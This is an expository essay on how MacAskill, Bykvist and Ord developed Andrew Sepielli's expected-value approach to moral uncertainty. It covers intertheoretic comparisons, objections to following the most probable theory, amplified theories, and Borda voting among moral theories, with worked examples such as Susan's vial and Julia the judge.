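# How MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord built on Andrew Sepielli's work on moral uncertainty

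## Sepielli's expected-value rule and why the later authors kept it

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral claims are true, even when one knows all the relevant facts. A person with £20 may know exactly what the money would do if spent on malaria nets, and still not know whether it would be wrong to eat out instead, because they do not know how much they owe to distant strangers. People have to act before they can settle such questions, and philosophers have asked whether there is a sensible way to do so. One answer, borrowed from the theory of choice under risk, is to weight each moral possibility by how likely it seems, take account of how much would be at stake if it were true, and choose the act that does best on average. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, proposed a version of this in *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009). William MacAskill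 adopted the idea in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and again with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks utilitarianism somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in it. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory. On a theory that gives moral weight to animal welfare, for example, vegetarian risotto is more choiceworthy than an equally tasty plate of foie gras. MacAskill and colleagues call an option permissible on a theory when no available option is more choiceworthy. They use "appropriate" for a separate judgement about what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same credences would prefer. An act can therefore be appropriate but wrong on every theory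 the person takes seriously.

Theories also differ in how much structure they give to their rankings. An ordinal theory gives only an order, for instance that murder is worse than theft and theft worse than lying, but not how much worse. An interval-scale theory (MacAskill's thesis calls it cardinal) also fixes the relative size of the gaps, for instance that the step from theft to murder is a hundred times the step from lying to theft. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a function CW represents an interval-scale theory, so does k × CW + c for any positive k and any c, because the ratios between gaps stay the same. An ordinal theory can be represented by any numbers that preserve the order. Averaging across theories requires interval-scale information and a common unit, which is why the later authors do not apply the rule everywhere.

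### Sepielli's rule and its predecessors

In his 2009 paper, Sepielli uses what he calls practical comparatives, which are claims that compare one act with another. To find an act's expected objective value, a person assigns a probability to each comparative, multiplies it by the value the act would have if that comparative were true, and adds up the results. Someone unsure about eating meat needs some credence that eating it is better than abstaining, some credence that it is worse, and an idea of how much better or worse. They do not have to divide their belief among complete systems such as Kantianism and utilitarianism.

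The obvious alternative to the expected-value rule is to do whatever is most probably right. Sepielli rejected that in his 2010 doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University because it ignores how bad an act would be if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose a person has credence 0.8 that act A is better than act B by one unit, and credence 0.2 that B is better than A by ten. Doing what is most probably right means choosing A. But the expected advantage of A over B is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the expected-value rule favours B.

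Sepielli was already arguing this way in July 2008, in the comments on a blog post, *Introducing 'Merely Normative' Risk* (2008). The blogger had asked whether moral risks deserve full weight, some weight or none, and had found a problem case for full weight. Firing a gun out of the window might have a 1% chance of killing someone. A person who also allowed a 1% chance that masturbation is as bad as killing would, if moral risks get full weight, have to regard the two acts as equally risky. In a comment signed "Andrew S.", Sepielli replied that every party to the debate should let credences determine what it is rational to do, and that the disagreement is over how. He added that strange credences also lead to strange conclusions about factual matters. A person with credence 0.01 that snapping their fingers kills someone may be rationally required never to snap them. This seems right, but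 it means that the rule's only protection against fringe moral views is whatever keeps a person's credences reasonable.

Sepielli shares credit for the rule with other philosophers. Graham Oddie (1995), Ted Lockhart (2000) and Jacob Ross (2006) had all published on the question before Sepielli's 2009 paper, and MacAskill cites them alongside Sepielli and Alexander Guerrero as philosophers who had suggested that there are norms for cases of moral uncertainty. Lockhart's conclusion was particularly close to Sepielli's. In a 2006 review of Lockhart's book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli summarized the main argument as ending in the advice to maximize "expected moral rightness". Sepielli's 2009 paper added the formulation in terms of comparatives and the background ranking, a device for comparing stakes that relies on a ranking of options that rival views share. Catholic theologians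 had debated related questions centuries earlier, and MacAskill and colleagues refer readers to Sepielli's dissertation for that history.

The case for the expected-value rule is mostly the work of MacAskill and Ord, and the book chapter that defends it draws heavily on their 2019 article. According to the book's acknowledgements, most of its chapters are based partly on MacAskill's thesis, which Bykvist and John Broome supervised. Many passages of the thesis cite unpublished work by Ord, and MacAskill credits a five-hour first meeting with Ord for his confidence to pursue the topic. The thesis chapter on ordinal theories corresponds to MacAskill's 2016 paper in *Mind*, "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem", which provides most of the book's third chapter. The replies to objections in the first chapter draw on Bykvist's papers. The chapter on non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements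 are not beliefs, comes from two papers by Bykvist and Jonas Olson, who were in dispute with Sepielli on the subject.

### Susan's choice

MacAskill gives the rule as a formula. For a person with credences C(T₁) to C(Tₙ) in theories T₁ to Tₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on the first theory, and so on. The appropriate options are those with the highest total.

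The book's main example is Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers completely, at 100. If Susan divides it, both survive at 49. Susan is sure that welfare should be added up. She has credence 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 that it counts exactly as much as human welfare.

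| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The split is second best on both views, so Susan can be certain that it is not the best act and, in the authors' terminology, that it is wrong. But it falls short of the best act by one point on the first view and two on the second, whereas each alternative risks a shortfall of 50. Susan's credence is evenly divided, but on these figures the split has the highest expected value whenever her credence that chimpanzees count fully is between about 0.02 and 0.96. An earlier version of the case, in the thesis, has one human and two chimpanzees. Its table gives curing the human alone a value of 0 on the view that chimpanzees count, which looks like a slip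 because the text implies 100, but the split wins with either number.

The structure comes from a 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor cannot tell which of two drugs would cure a patient completely and which would be fatal, while a third drug is safe but gives only partial relief. In the book's retelling, the doctor is unsure which of two conditions the patient has. Two drugs each cure one condition and kill a patient who has the other, while a third almost completely cures either. Prescribing anything but the third would be reckless. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be morally reckless, in the same way, for Susan not to split the vial.

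They also use the case against Ross, who framed the problem as deciding which ethical theories to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming at the option it ranks best. Susan should not aim at the option that either theory ranks best. If she instead accepted a third theory that hedges between the two, she would be accepting a theory she knows to be false. Sepielli avoids this problem because his question is about acts from the start.

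The two views in Susan's case are easy to put on a single scale because they agree on what Anne's welfare is worth. In most moral disagreements, the views are harder to compare.

### The case against following the likeliest view

MacAskill and colleagues begin their defence of the rule by remarking that it "has so far received little in the way of positive argument". This undersells Sepielli, since the first part of his 2010 dissertation consists of arguments for maximizing expected value and replies to arguments against it. The book even cites the dissertation for one of its main arguments. The remark is fairer to Sepielli's 2009 paper, which focuses largely on how to compare stakes. MacAskill and colleagues also call their argument that both the probability of a theory and the size of the stakes should count "novel". Their cases may be new, but Sepielli had already rejected acting on the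 most probable view for the same reason.

Their most original contribution is probably an argument against My Favorite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one has most credence in. Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman later defended a refined version. Some faults in the simple version are fairly easy to repair. For example, if the favourite theory permits every option, the rule gives no reason to prefer an act that is certainly permissible to one that might be wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman fix this by breaking the tie with the second-favourite theory, then the third, and so on.

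The deeper problem, which MacAskill credits to Ord, is how to count theories. Sophie has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist view, and must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. If she should follow her favourite theory, the one she has most credence in, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The non-consequentialist view is now her favourite, so she should not kill, even though both forms of utilitarianism imply that she should and her total credence in them is still 0.6.

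Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This settles how to count theories but produces a great many of them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She does not know exactly how much more, so she divides her 0.98 equally among 98 versions that disagree only in rare cases. Utilitarianism is now her favourite theory, at 2% against 1% for each version of prioritarianism, and on Gustafsson and Torpman's view she should follow it even when the act is wrong on all 98 prioritarian versions. Gustafsson has since suggested grouping theories whose stakes are comparable and following the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if none of Tracy's theories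 are comparable, she should still follow utilitarianism under this proposal.

The expected-value rule avoids this problem because replacing one term weighted 0.6 with two terms weighted 0.3 each leaves the sum unchanged, as long as both forms of the theory assign the act the same value. Sepielli's comparatives avoid it even more directly, because Sophie's credence that killing the one is better than refraining is 0.6 however she labels the theories behind it. The book's framework allows something close to this, since its "theories" can be partial theories or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die.

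A natural fallback is My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing the act most likely to be permissible, which does not depend on how one counts theories. Lockhart considered and rejected it, and Sepielli's dissertation opposes essentially the same rule. In his thesis, MacAskill objects that it can make a person's choices go in a circle. In his example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories that value four options as follows.

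| Theory | Credence | Value of A | Value of A′ | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Theory 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Theory 3 | 0.34 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

She starts with A and trades it for C, which is better on theories 2 and 3. She then trades C for B, which is better on 1 and 2, and B for A′, which is better on 1 and 3. She ends with A′, which is worse than A on every theory. If the three scales are comparable, the expected-value rule scores A at 3.00 and C at 2.68, so she keeps A. MacAskill thought the objection serious but perhaps not fatal, and the book's case against My Favorite Option doesn't use it. That may be because the authors concede in the book that their own full account can produce intransitive choices across different situations.

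They rely instead on stakes. Suppose a person is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it and 49% confident that it is worse, and can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Holding back is a minor mistake on the likelier view, but going ahead is gravely wrong on the other. My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option both imply that the person should go ahead because of a two-point difference in confidence, which does seem reckless. But the example persuades only if "minor" on one theory and "grave" on another are measured on a shared scale, and Gustafsson and Torpman deny that there is one. MacAskill and colleagues leave their answer to later chapters, so at this stage they have shown only that stakes matter if they are comparable.

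### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The fact that stakes matter does not establish that one should maximize expected value, so MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts, for which expected value is the standard approach. They cite Sepielli's dissertation for this argument. People can be uncertain about many kinds of propositions, including biological and historical ones, and necessary and contingent ones, and nobody thinks that each kind needs its own theory of decision. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

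Sepielli had been drawing this parallel between factual and moral uncertainty for some time. *Evidence, Reasons and Normative Doubts* (2008), a follow-up on the same blog, presents a schema from correspondence that Sepielli thought fitted both factual and moral hypotheses: if some hypothesis is true, I have a reason not to do this; I give the hypothesis some probability; so, relative to my beliefs, I have a reason not to do it. A later handbook chapter, Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, opens with a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, though it will almost certainly prove unnecessary. Sepielli then asks why a moral claim that is probably false, but very important if true, should not guide action in the same way.

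MacAskill and colleagues respond to the objection that moral truths are necessary, and so have no real chance of being otherwise, with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer is necessary, but a person who has not worked it out should still have credence 0.1 that it is a 7 and be willing to pay ten cents for the bet. They add a case in which someone cannot tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Another Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to spend a good deal to find out which one she had before deciding what to eat. This seems to be the better argument, because it does not depend on any view about the nature of moral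 truth.

Brian Hedden disputes the parallel in *Does mite make right?* (2016). Hedden argues that the reasons for wanting a theory of factual uncertainty do not carry over to moral uncertainty, because facts may be inaccessible even in principle and ignorance of them can excuse, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle and ignorance of them arguably does not excuse. The π example answers the point about access, since anyone could in principle calculate the digit, but not the point about blame. Sepielli, however, wanted a rule because a person may want to do whatever there is most reason to do without knowing which act that is. Such a person can "bumble into success", as Sepielli (2017) puts it, but cannot choose an act as the one there is most reason to do. They need some other way to decide, whether or not their ignorance would excuse them.

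The analogy also determines how firmly MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are committed to the plain average. Lara Buchak argued in 2013 for a risk-weighted form of expected utility theory, on which a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In a note, they say they are open to this view. Their primary claim is that one should maximize risk-weighted choiceworthiness if and only if the risk-weighted theory is correct for factual uncertainty, and they assume the plain version for clarity. Sepielli likewise leaves open whether the right rule is expected value or something more risk-averse, and asks only that moral and factual uncertainty be treated in roughly the same way.

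Moderate risk aversion would not change which option Susan should choose. If she squares the probability of the better outcome, a common way to model such caution, the split scores 49 + 0.25 × 49, or 61.25, against 50 for giving everything to Anne and 25 for giving everything to Charlotte. Only extreme caution would favour giving everything to Anne, which guarantees 50, over the split, which guarantees 49. For theories that have less in common than Susan's, however, risk-weighting requires more information than the plain expected-value rule. To know which outcome is worse, a person has to compare levels of choiceworthiness across theories as well as differences, and MacAskill and colleagues leave comparisons of levels out of the book.

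## Comparing what is at stake on different moral theories

To apply the expected-value rule, a person has to know how a difference in choiceworthiness between two options on one theory compares with a difference on another. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and several critics treat it as a decisive objection to the rule.

The problem comes from how choiceworthiness numbers are defined. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C. On the usual account, which MacAskill and colleagues set out before disputing it, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if, on that theory, B for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as a coin toss between A and C. Such judgements leave the unit arbitrary, so 10, 5 and 0 represent the theory just as well as 1,000, 500 and 0. Now consider someone choosing between A and C who has credence 0.5 in this theory and 0.5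 in another, on which C is better than A by 20. C has the higher expected choiceworthiness on the first set of numbers and A does on the second, but nothing in either theory shows which set to use.

Some philosophers concluded that neither set could be right. James Hudson (1989) imagined an agent who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realization is the only thing of intrinsic value. Hudson argued that this agent cannot believe in any common measure, because the agent is sure that one of the two is worthless. John Broome likened averaging across theories to averaging a distance and a speed. MacAskill finds the sceptics' arguments weak because they typically generalize from one or two examples.

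### Sepielli's background ranking

Sepielli's 2009 answer starts from the idea that someone who cannot tell whether a certain act is wrong may still be confident about how a range of other acts compare, including how large the gaps between them are. These comparisons form the background ranking. The person also holds "practical conditionals", which state where the disputed act would fall in that ranking if each moral possibility were true. Since each possibility puts the act at a different point on the same scale, the person can tell what is at stake.

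In the later handbook chapter, Sepielli illustrates the idea with a shopper deciding whether to buy factory-farmed meat. The shopper is confident that (A) harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers is slightly better than (B) buying an alternative to the meat, and that B is much better than (C) subsidizing the cruel treatment of human beings. She is unsure where buying the meat ranks. It would slightly raise farm workers' wages, so if the treatment of the animals does not matter, it is equivalent to A. If mistreating animals is as bad as mistreating humans, it is equivalent to C.

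Suppose the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 50, and she has credence 0.9 in the first possibility and 0.1 in the second. The expected advantage of buying the meat over the alternative is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so she should buy the alternative. She should do so whenever her credence in the second possibility is above 1/51, or about 2%. Multiplying both gaps by 100 changes −4.1 to −410 but doesn't change the choice, because both possibilities use the same ranking.

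The 2009 paper acknowledges that this simple version needs extending. People may divide their credence among many comparatives, hold many conditionals and rely on more than one background ranking. The complication that turned out to be serious is that their rankings may also be only "partially cocardinal", meaning that the relative sizes of the gaps match in some places but not throughout.

### Annie and Betty

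Sepielli credits Toby Ord with finding the flaw, citing a personal communication from 2008, before the paper was published. He also credits Brian Hedden with pointing it out. MacAskill states the principle Ord objected to as a formula. If two theories give the same ratio between the A–B gap and the B–C gap, then the A–B gap is the same size on both theories.

MacAskill's example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism. The utilitarian values a life at its length in years, and the prioritarian at the square root of its length. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. On both theories, the gap between saving both and saving only Annie equals the gap between saving only Annie and saving neither. The ratio of the gaps is therefore 1 on each theory, so the formula implies that the gaps are the same size on both theories.

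| Years each has already lived | Utilitarian value of nine more years | Prioritarian value of nine more years | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.544 | about 16.5 |

The thesis rounds 0.544 to 0.5 and gets 18 in the last row, which doesn't affect the argument. The same formula gives two exchange rates for the same pair of theories.

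The choice of exchange rate can change what a person should do. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two theories has a drug that can give either nine more years to a 16-year-old or twelve more years to a 64-year-old. The utilitarian prefers treating the older patient by 3 units. The prioritarian prefers treating the younger by 1 − (√76 − √64), or about 0.28 units. At the first exchange rate, the prioritarian's 0.28 equals about 2.5 utilitarian units, which is less than 3, so the older patient should get the drug. At the second, it equals about 4.7, so the younger patient should get it.

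Sepielli gives a more abstract version with five actions, A to E. Suppose the successive gaps between them are 1, 1, 4 and 4 on one theory, and 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the other. The ratio between the top two gaps is the same on both theories, and so is the ratio between the bottom two. But rescaling the second theory so that its top gaps equal the first theory's makes the bottom gaps more unequal across the theories than before.

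How much of Sepielli's proposal this refutes depends on how one reads the proposal, and MacAskill is not consistent about it. In a note to the third chapter of the thesis, he writes that Ross and Sepielli make suggestions that "could be interpreted on these lines", while the fourth chapter and the later book present the formula as Sepielli's view. The woman at the meat counter can do the sum without the formula, and without contradiction, if she already believes that cruelty to humans is equally bad whatever the truth about animals, because that belief gives her a single scale. But her comparison then rests on that belief, which the shared ranking does not justify. A sceptic can still ask what entitles her to assume that the gaps are equal in size as well as in proportion. Sepielli seems to agree, since he writes in the handbook chapter that the 2009 proposal "will not work". He had already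 dropped it in his 2010 dissertation, as MacAskill notes. The objection therefore shows that the background ranking does not explain why theories are comparable, but people who already have a common scale can still reason in the way Sepielli described.

The objection is less fair to Jacob Ross, whose 2006 proposal MacAskill groups with Sepielli's. Ross looked for pairs of options where "we know that the difference between their values is the same" on both theories. As quoted, his proposal does not rely on inferring equal size from equal ratios, so the case of Annie and Betty does not show that it is inconsistent. MacAskill also makes a better complaint, that Ross does not explain what it is for a difference in value to be the same on two theories.

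### Other places to look for a common measure

Another suggestion in Sepielli's dissertation is that certain paradigm acts might define the unit, as a particular lump of metal once defined the kilogram. The difference between listening to music and killing for fun, for example, would then be the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that the size of this difference varies greatly between ethical egoism and utilitarianism. This objection itself compares sizes across theories, so Sepielli could reasonably ask what measure they are using. Their second example is better. On total utilitarianism, the value of my enjoying a cup of tea is the same however many people exist, while on average utilitarianism it shrinks as the population grows. If the cup of tea sets the unit, the exchange rate between the two theories depends on the size of the population, and there seems to be no principled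 way to choose which size to use, which is the same problem that arose with Annie and Betty.

Sepielli also suggested measuring choiceworthiness by blame. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, differences in choiceworthiness on two theories are equal for a person if she would be equally disposed to blame someone for the worse act in each case, supposing the relevant theory were true. They object that she might be too easygoing to blame anybody, or so depressed by the truth of one theory that she had little energy for blame. Using the amount of blame that would be fitting instead avoids this problem but leaves open where numerical degrees of fitting blame come from, a difficulty they credit Stefan Riedener with raising.

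Ross also proposes inferring the stakes from judgements about what is appropriate. If a person has credence 0.1 in a theory that favours A and 0.9 in one that favours B, and it is appropriate to choose A, then the difference between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. Riedener and Broome both endorse this view. MacAskill and colleagues think it "puts the cart before the horse". In their example, Kate has credence 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give to the global poor. It seems appropriate for her to give because much more is at stake if Singer is right, so the judgement about stakes comes first. It is not clear that this settles the matter, since on the usual account rankings of gambles determine the size of differences within a single theory in much the same way. Someone who accepts that account has some reason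 to extend it to gambles over theories. MacAskill and colleagues can resist this extension only because they also reject the usual account.

Sepielli came to prefer a different idea from Ross's paper, that moral theories share underlying values such as equality or the badness of pain. He distinguishes "exogenous" solutions, which impose a comparison from outside, from "endogenous" ones, which find it in the theories themselves. Lockhart's rule, which treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, is exogenous, and Sepielli doubts that such rules solve the problem at all. Ross's idea is endogenous, and Sepielli judges it "superior to mine". Still, two theories might both value equality without giving it the same weight.

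Christian Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), builds a more modest account on shared content. Clara is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure has value, but unsure whether beauty has value too. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p in a theory on which both do. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and an amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory an aestheton. The expected value of an option is then

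EV = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

If p is 0.75, an option with 4 hedons and 20 aesthetons scores 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 9, slightly less than the 10 scored by an option with 10 hedons and no beauty. The sum works because Clara is certain of the value of pleasure. Tarsney grants that she would have no obvious reason to treat a hedon as worth the same on both theories if she believed in the first only on the assumption that value is an objective feature of the world, and in the second only on the assumption that value depends on what people care about.

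Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough in common a comparability class. Two theories with no content in common can belong to the same class if a third connects them. A view on which only pleasure matters and a view on which only knowledge matters become comparable if the person also has some credence in a view that weighs pleasure against knowledge. But these links can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone for whom a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on a second, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. Together, these imply that one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney's full account avoids the contradiction by requiring the person to have some belief that explains why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question,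 because the sceptic denies that anyone needs to have such beliefs. Their reply seems right as an objection to how Tarsney explains comparisons. It matters less for his paper's conclusion, because Tarsney sets out to show only that comparisons are sometimes possible, so that their failure elsewhere is no objection to hedging in general.

### Amplified theories

MacAskill's own account starts from a possibility that the usual account rules out, which is that two theories can rank every option identically and agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman believes that her relatives' welfare counts five times as much as a stranger's, and then comes to believe that everyone's counts equally. She might decide that family ties add nothing, and so give her relatives the weight she used to give strangers, or she might decide that she has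 a kind of kinship with everyone, and so give strangers the weight she used to give her relatives. MacAskill calls the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. Everything is five times as important on the second view, so MacAskill calls it an amplified version of the first.

The Benthamite and kinship views explain differently why saving a life is good. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed on adopting the Benthamite view, but perhaps to feel a new sense of connection on adopting the kinship view. She might also find one more plausible than the other. The book adds to the thesis's list of differences that each view keeps a different part of what she used to believe. The two views can also call for different choices. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a non-consequentialist view on which a certain act is worse than refraining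 by 1. If the act is better than refraining by 2 on the Benthamite view, it is better by 10 on the kinship view. Its expected advantage is then 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4 if her utilitarianism is Benthamite and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 = 1.2 if it is the kinship view.

A sceptic would not accept all of this as evidence. The last difference follows only if stakes are already comparable across theories, and a different explanation of why killing is wrong need not make it more wrong. The example is persuasive mainly because her change of mind is easy to understand. People seem able to conclude that strangers matter more than they had thought, rather than that their families matter less.

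If amplified theories are possible, a theory has to contain more than its ranking of options and gambles. To explain what else it contains, MacAskill turns to a debate about physical quantities such as mass. Comparativists hold that relations like "heavier than" are fundamental, while absolutists hold that these relations follow from the mass each object has on its own. Only absolutists can make sense of a world exactly like ours except that everything is twice as massive. MacAskill draws on an absolutist theory by Brent Mundy (1987) to propose that choiceworthiness is likewise a property that an option has to some degree. The same degrees exist whichever moral theory is true, so they form a common scale. Saying that more is at stake on one theory than on another means that the options would be further apart on this scale if the first theory were true.

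The proposal gives Ross's and Sepielli's idea a smaller role. In the thesis, MacAskill suggests that when parts of two theories "agree", the options have the same degree of choiceworthiness on both. Common ground can still help people judge which comparisons are true, but it no longer makes them true.

### Objections to the common scale

The common scale depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions. An absolutist about mass has to hold that masses exist in every metaphysically possible world, but MacAskill has to hold that degrees of choiceworthiness exist in every world that might, for all the person knows, be the actual one. He concedes in the thesis that nobody should be certain of this. He recommends that a person put most of her credence in absolutism and compare theories on that basis, and that with the rest she treat them as incomparable and use a voting method.

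MacAskill and colleagues answer two further objections from Tarsney in the book's notes. The first is that even if options have these properties, it does not follow that the theories people believe in refer to them. They reply that their account applies only given a particular view of the nature of morality, and that theories which presuppose different views may be incomparable. The second is that two people could have the same credences and make the same comparisons, except that everything one of them believes is an amplified version of what the other believes. There would be infinitely many such sets of beliefs, and a person would be almost bound to hold a mistaken one. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is possible. Their reply, which is brief for such a large problem, is that the degrees of choiceworthiness found in the actual world help determine which set a person has.

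Even if the scale exists, nobody can see where a theory lies on it. MacAskill and colleagues call their answer "rather deflationary". They think that to ask how utilitarianism compares with a theory of rights is to ask which amplification of each deserves most credence, and that people should approach this like other moral questions, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. The woman who gave up favouring her family should have most credence in the Benthamite view if its simplicity persuaded her, and in the kinship view if she was struck by how arbitrary it is who her relatives are.

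Sepielli reaches a similar position in the handbook chapter without the metaphysics. He describes a student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She still thinks cruelty to humans is as bad as she did before. Her credence is therefore in particular versions of the two views, and her beliefs include how the gaps on one compare with the gaps on the other. This describes the student well, but it does not explain what would make her comparison correct, as MacAskill's scale is meant to do.

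### Where comparison runs out

Amplified theories change how one should think about the earlier choice between the two patients, Annie and Betty. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person should spread her credence over many prioritarianisms with different stakes, giving very little to one on which a year of life in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth under utilitarianism. Suppose she divides her prioritarian credence equally between the two exchange rates. The younger patient's advantage is then worth about 3.6 utilitarian units on average, against 3 for the older patient, so the younger should get the drug.

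Average and total utilitarianism are harder to reconcile. In an example that MacAskill owes to Ord, option A gives N people a welfare of 100 each, B gives 10N people 99 each, and C gives 1,000N people 1 each. On both theories B is 99% as good as the best option, whatever N is, so it looks like a sensible hedge. Suppose a person has equal credence in the two theories and counts a point of average welfare as worth M points of total welfare. B beats A only if M is below 890N, and beats C only if M is above about 0.102N. When N is 1, M has to be below 890. When N is 10,000, it has to be above 1,020. No single exchange rate makes B the best choice in both cases. (The thesis uses N = 1 and N = 1,000, which conflict only because of mistakes in its arithmetic.)

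Hedden drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same two theories, average and total utilitarianism. If one unit of average welfare equals one unit of total welfare, a person should quadruple a population of 6 billion, even if this would halve average happiness, unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues do not think the comparison is discredited by such swamping, in which a theory dominates the decision even when the person thinks it very unlikely to be true. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but nobody would infer that the destruction of the planet was less bad than it seemed. They argue that swamping, if it is a problem, is a problem for maximizing expected value under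 any kind of uncertainty.

Some people, however, have good reason to deny that two theories are comparable. Beth, for example, is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but she is certain that if both do, no amount of one can be weighed against any amount of the other. It would be odd for her to think that pleasure and accomplishment become perfectly comparable if only one of them matters. MacAskill and colleagues therefore think she can reasonably regard the pleasure-only and accomplishment-only theories as incomparable. Spreading her credence over different exchange rates would not help, because she does not believe there is one.

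## Voting rules for theories that cannot be compared

Beth still has to choose between pleasure and accomplishment, and the expected-value rule cannot help her if there is no exchange rate between her theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord depart furthest from Sepielli on this problem. In the thesis, MacAskill objects that Sepielli treated maximizing expected value as "the" correct principle for moral uncertainty and, like Ross, Hudson and Gracely, never considered that the right rule might depend on how much information a person's theories supply. The book repeats the objection without naming Sepielli. The evidence against Sepielli is weak, since the thesis quotes only the word "the", but the idea that the right rule depends on the available information shapes the rest of the later theory.

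Incomparability had seemed an insurmountable problem because philosophers assumed that there must be a single rule for decisions under moral uncertainty. Ross thought that without comparisons there would be no rational basis for most choices, and Gracely fell back on My Favorite Theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can use whatever information her theories contain.

| What the theories supply | Recommended rule |
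|---|---|
| Sizes of gaps, on a common scale | Maximize expected choiceworthiness |
| Sizes of gaps, but no common scale | Variance voting |
| An order only | Borda Rule |

### An election among theories

MacAskill takes the last two rules from the study of voting, an approach he first published in the 2016 *Mind* paper. Social choice theorists study how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Since Amartya Sen's work of 1970, they have also studied which methods still work when preferences give only an order, or when nobody can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. MacAskill treats theories as voters and weights each vote by the decision-maker's credence in that theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) formally defines this correspondence, with actions as the candidates.

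The analogy is most useful for ordinal theories. MacAskill's example is Kant's ethics. He doubts that it makes sense to ask, even roughly, whether on Kant's view the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help someone in need.

In the main example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can convict him (A), call a retrial, which will clear him later with much less risk of a riot (B), or acquit him now (C).

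| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C, B, A |

Under the Borda Rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Julia multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. When there are no ties, counting only the options below gives the same order:

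- A: 35 × 2 + 34 × 0 + 31 × 0 = 70
- B: 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134
- C: 35 × 0 + 34 × 1 + 31 × 2 = 96

B wins, although A is most likely to be best. Under both My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option, Julia would convict a man she believes innocent because of a one-point difference in credence. Both rules use only each theory's top-ranked option, so they give B no credit for ranking first or second on every theory.

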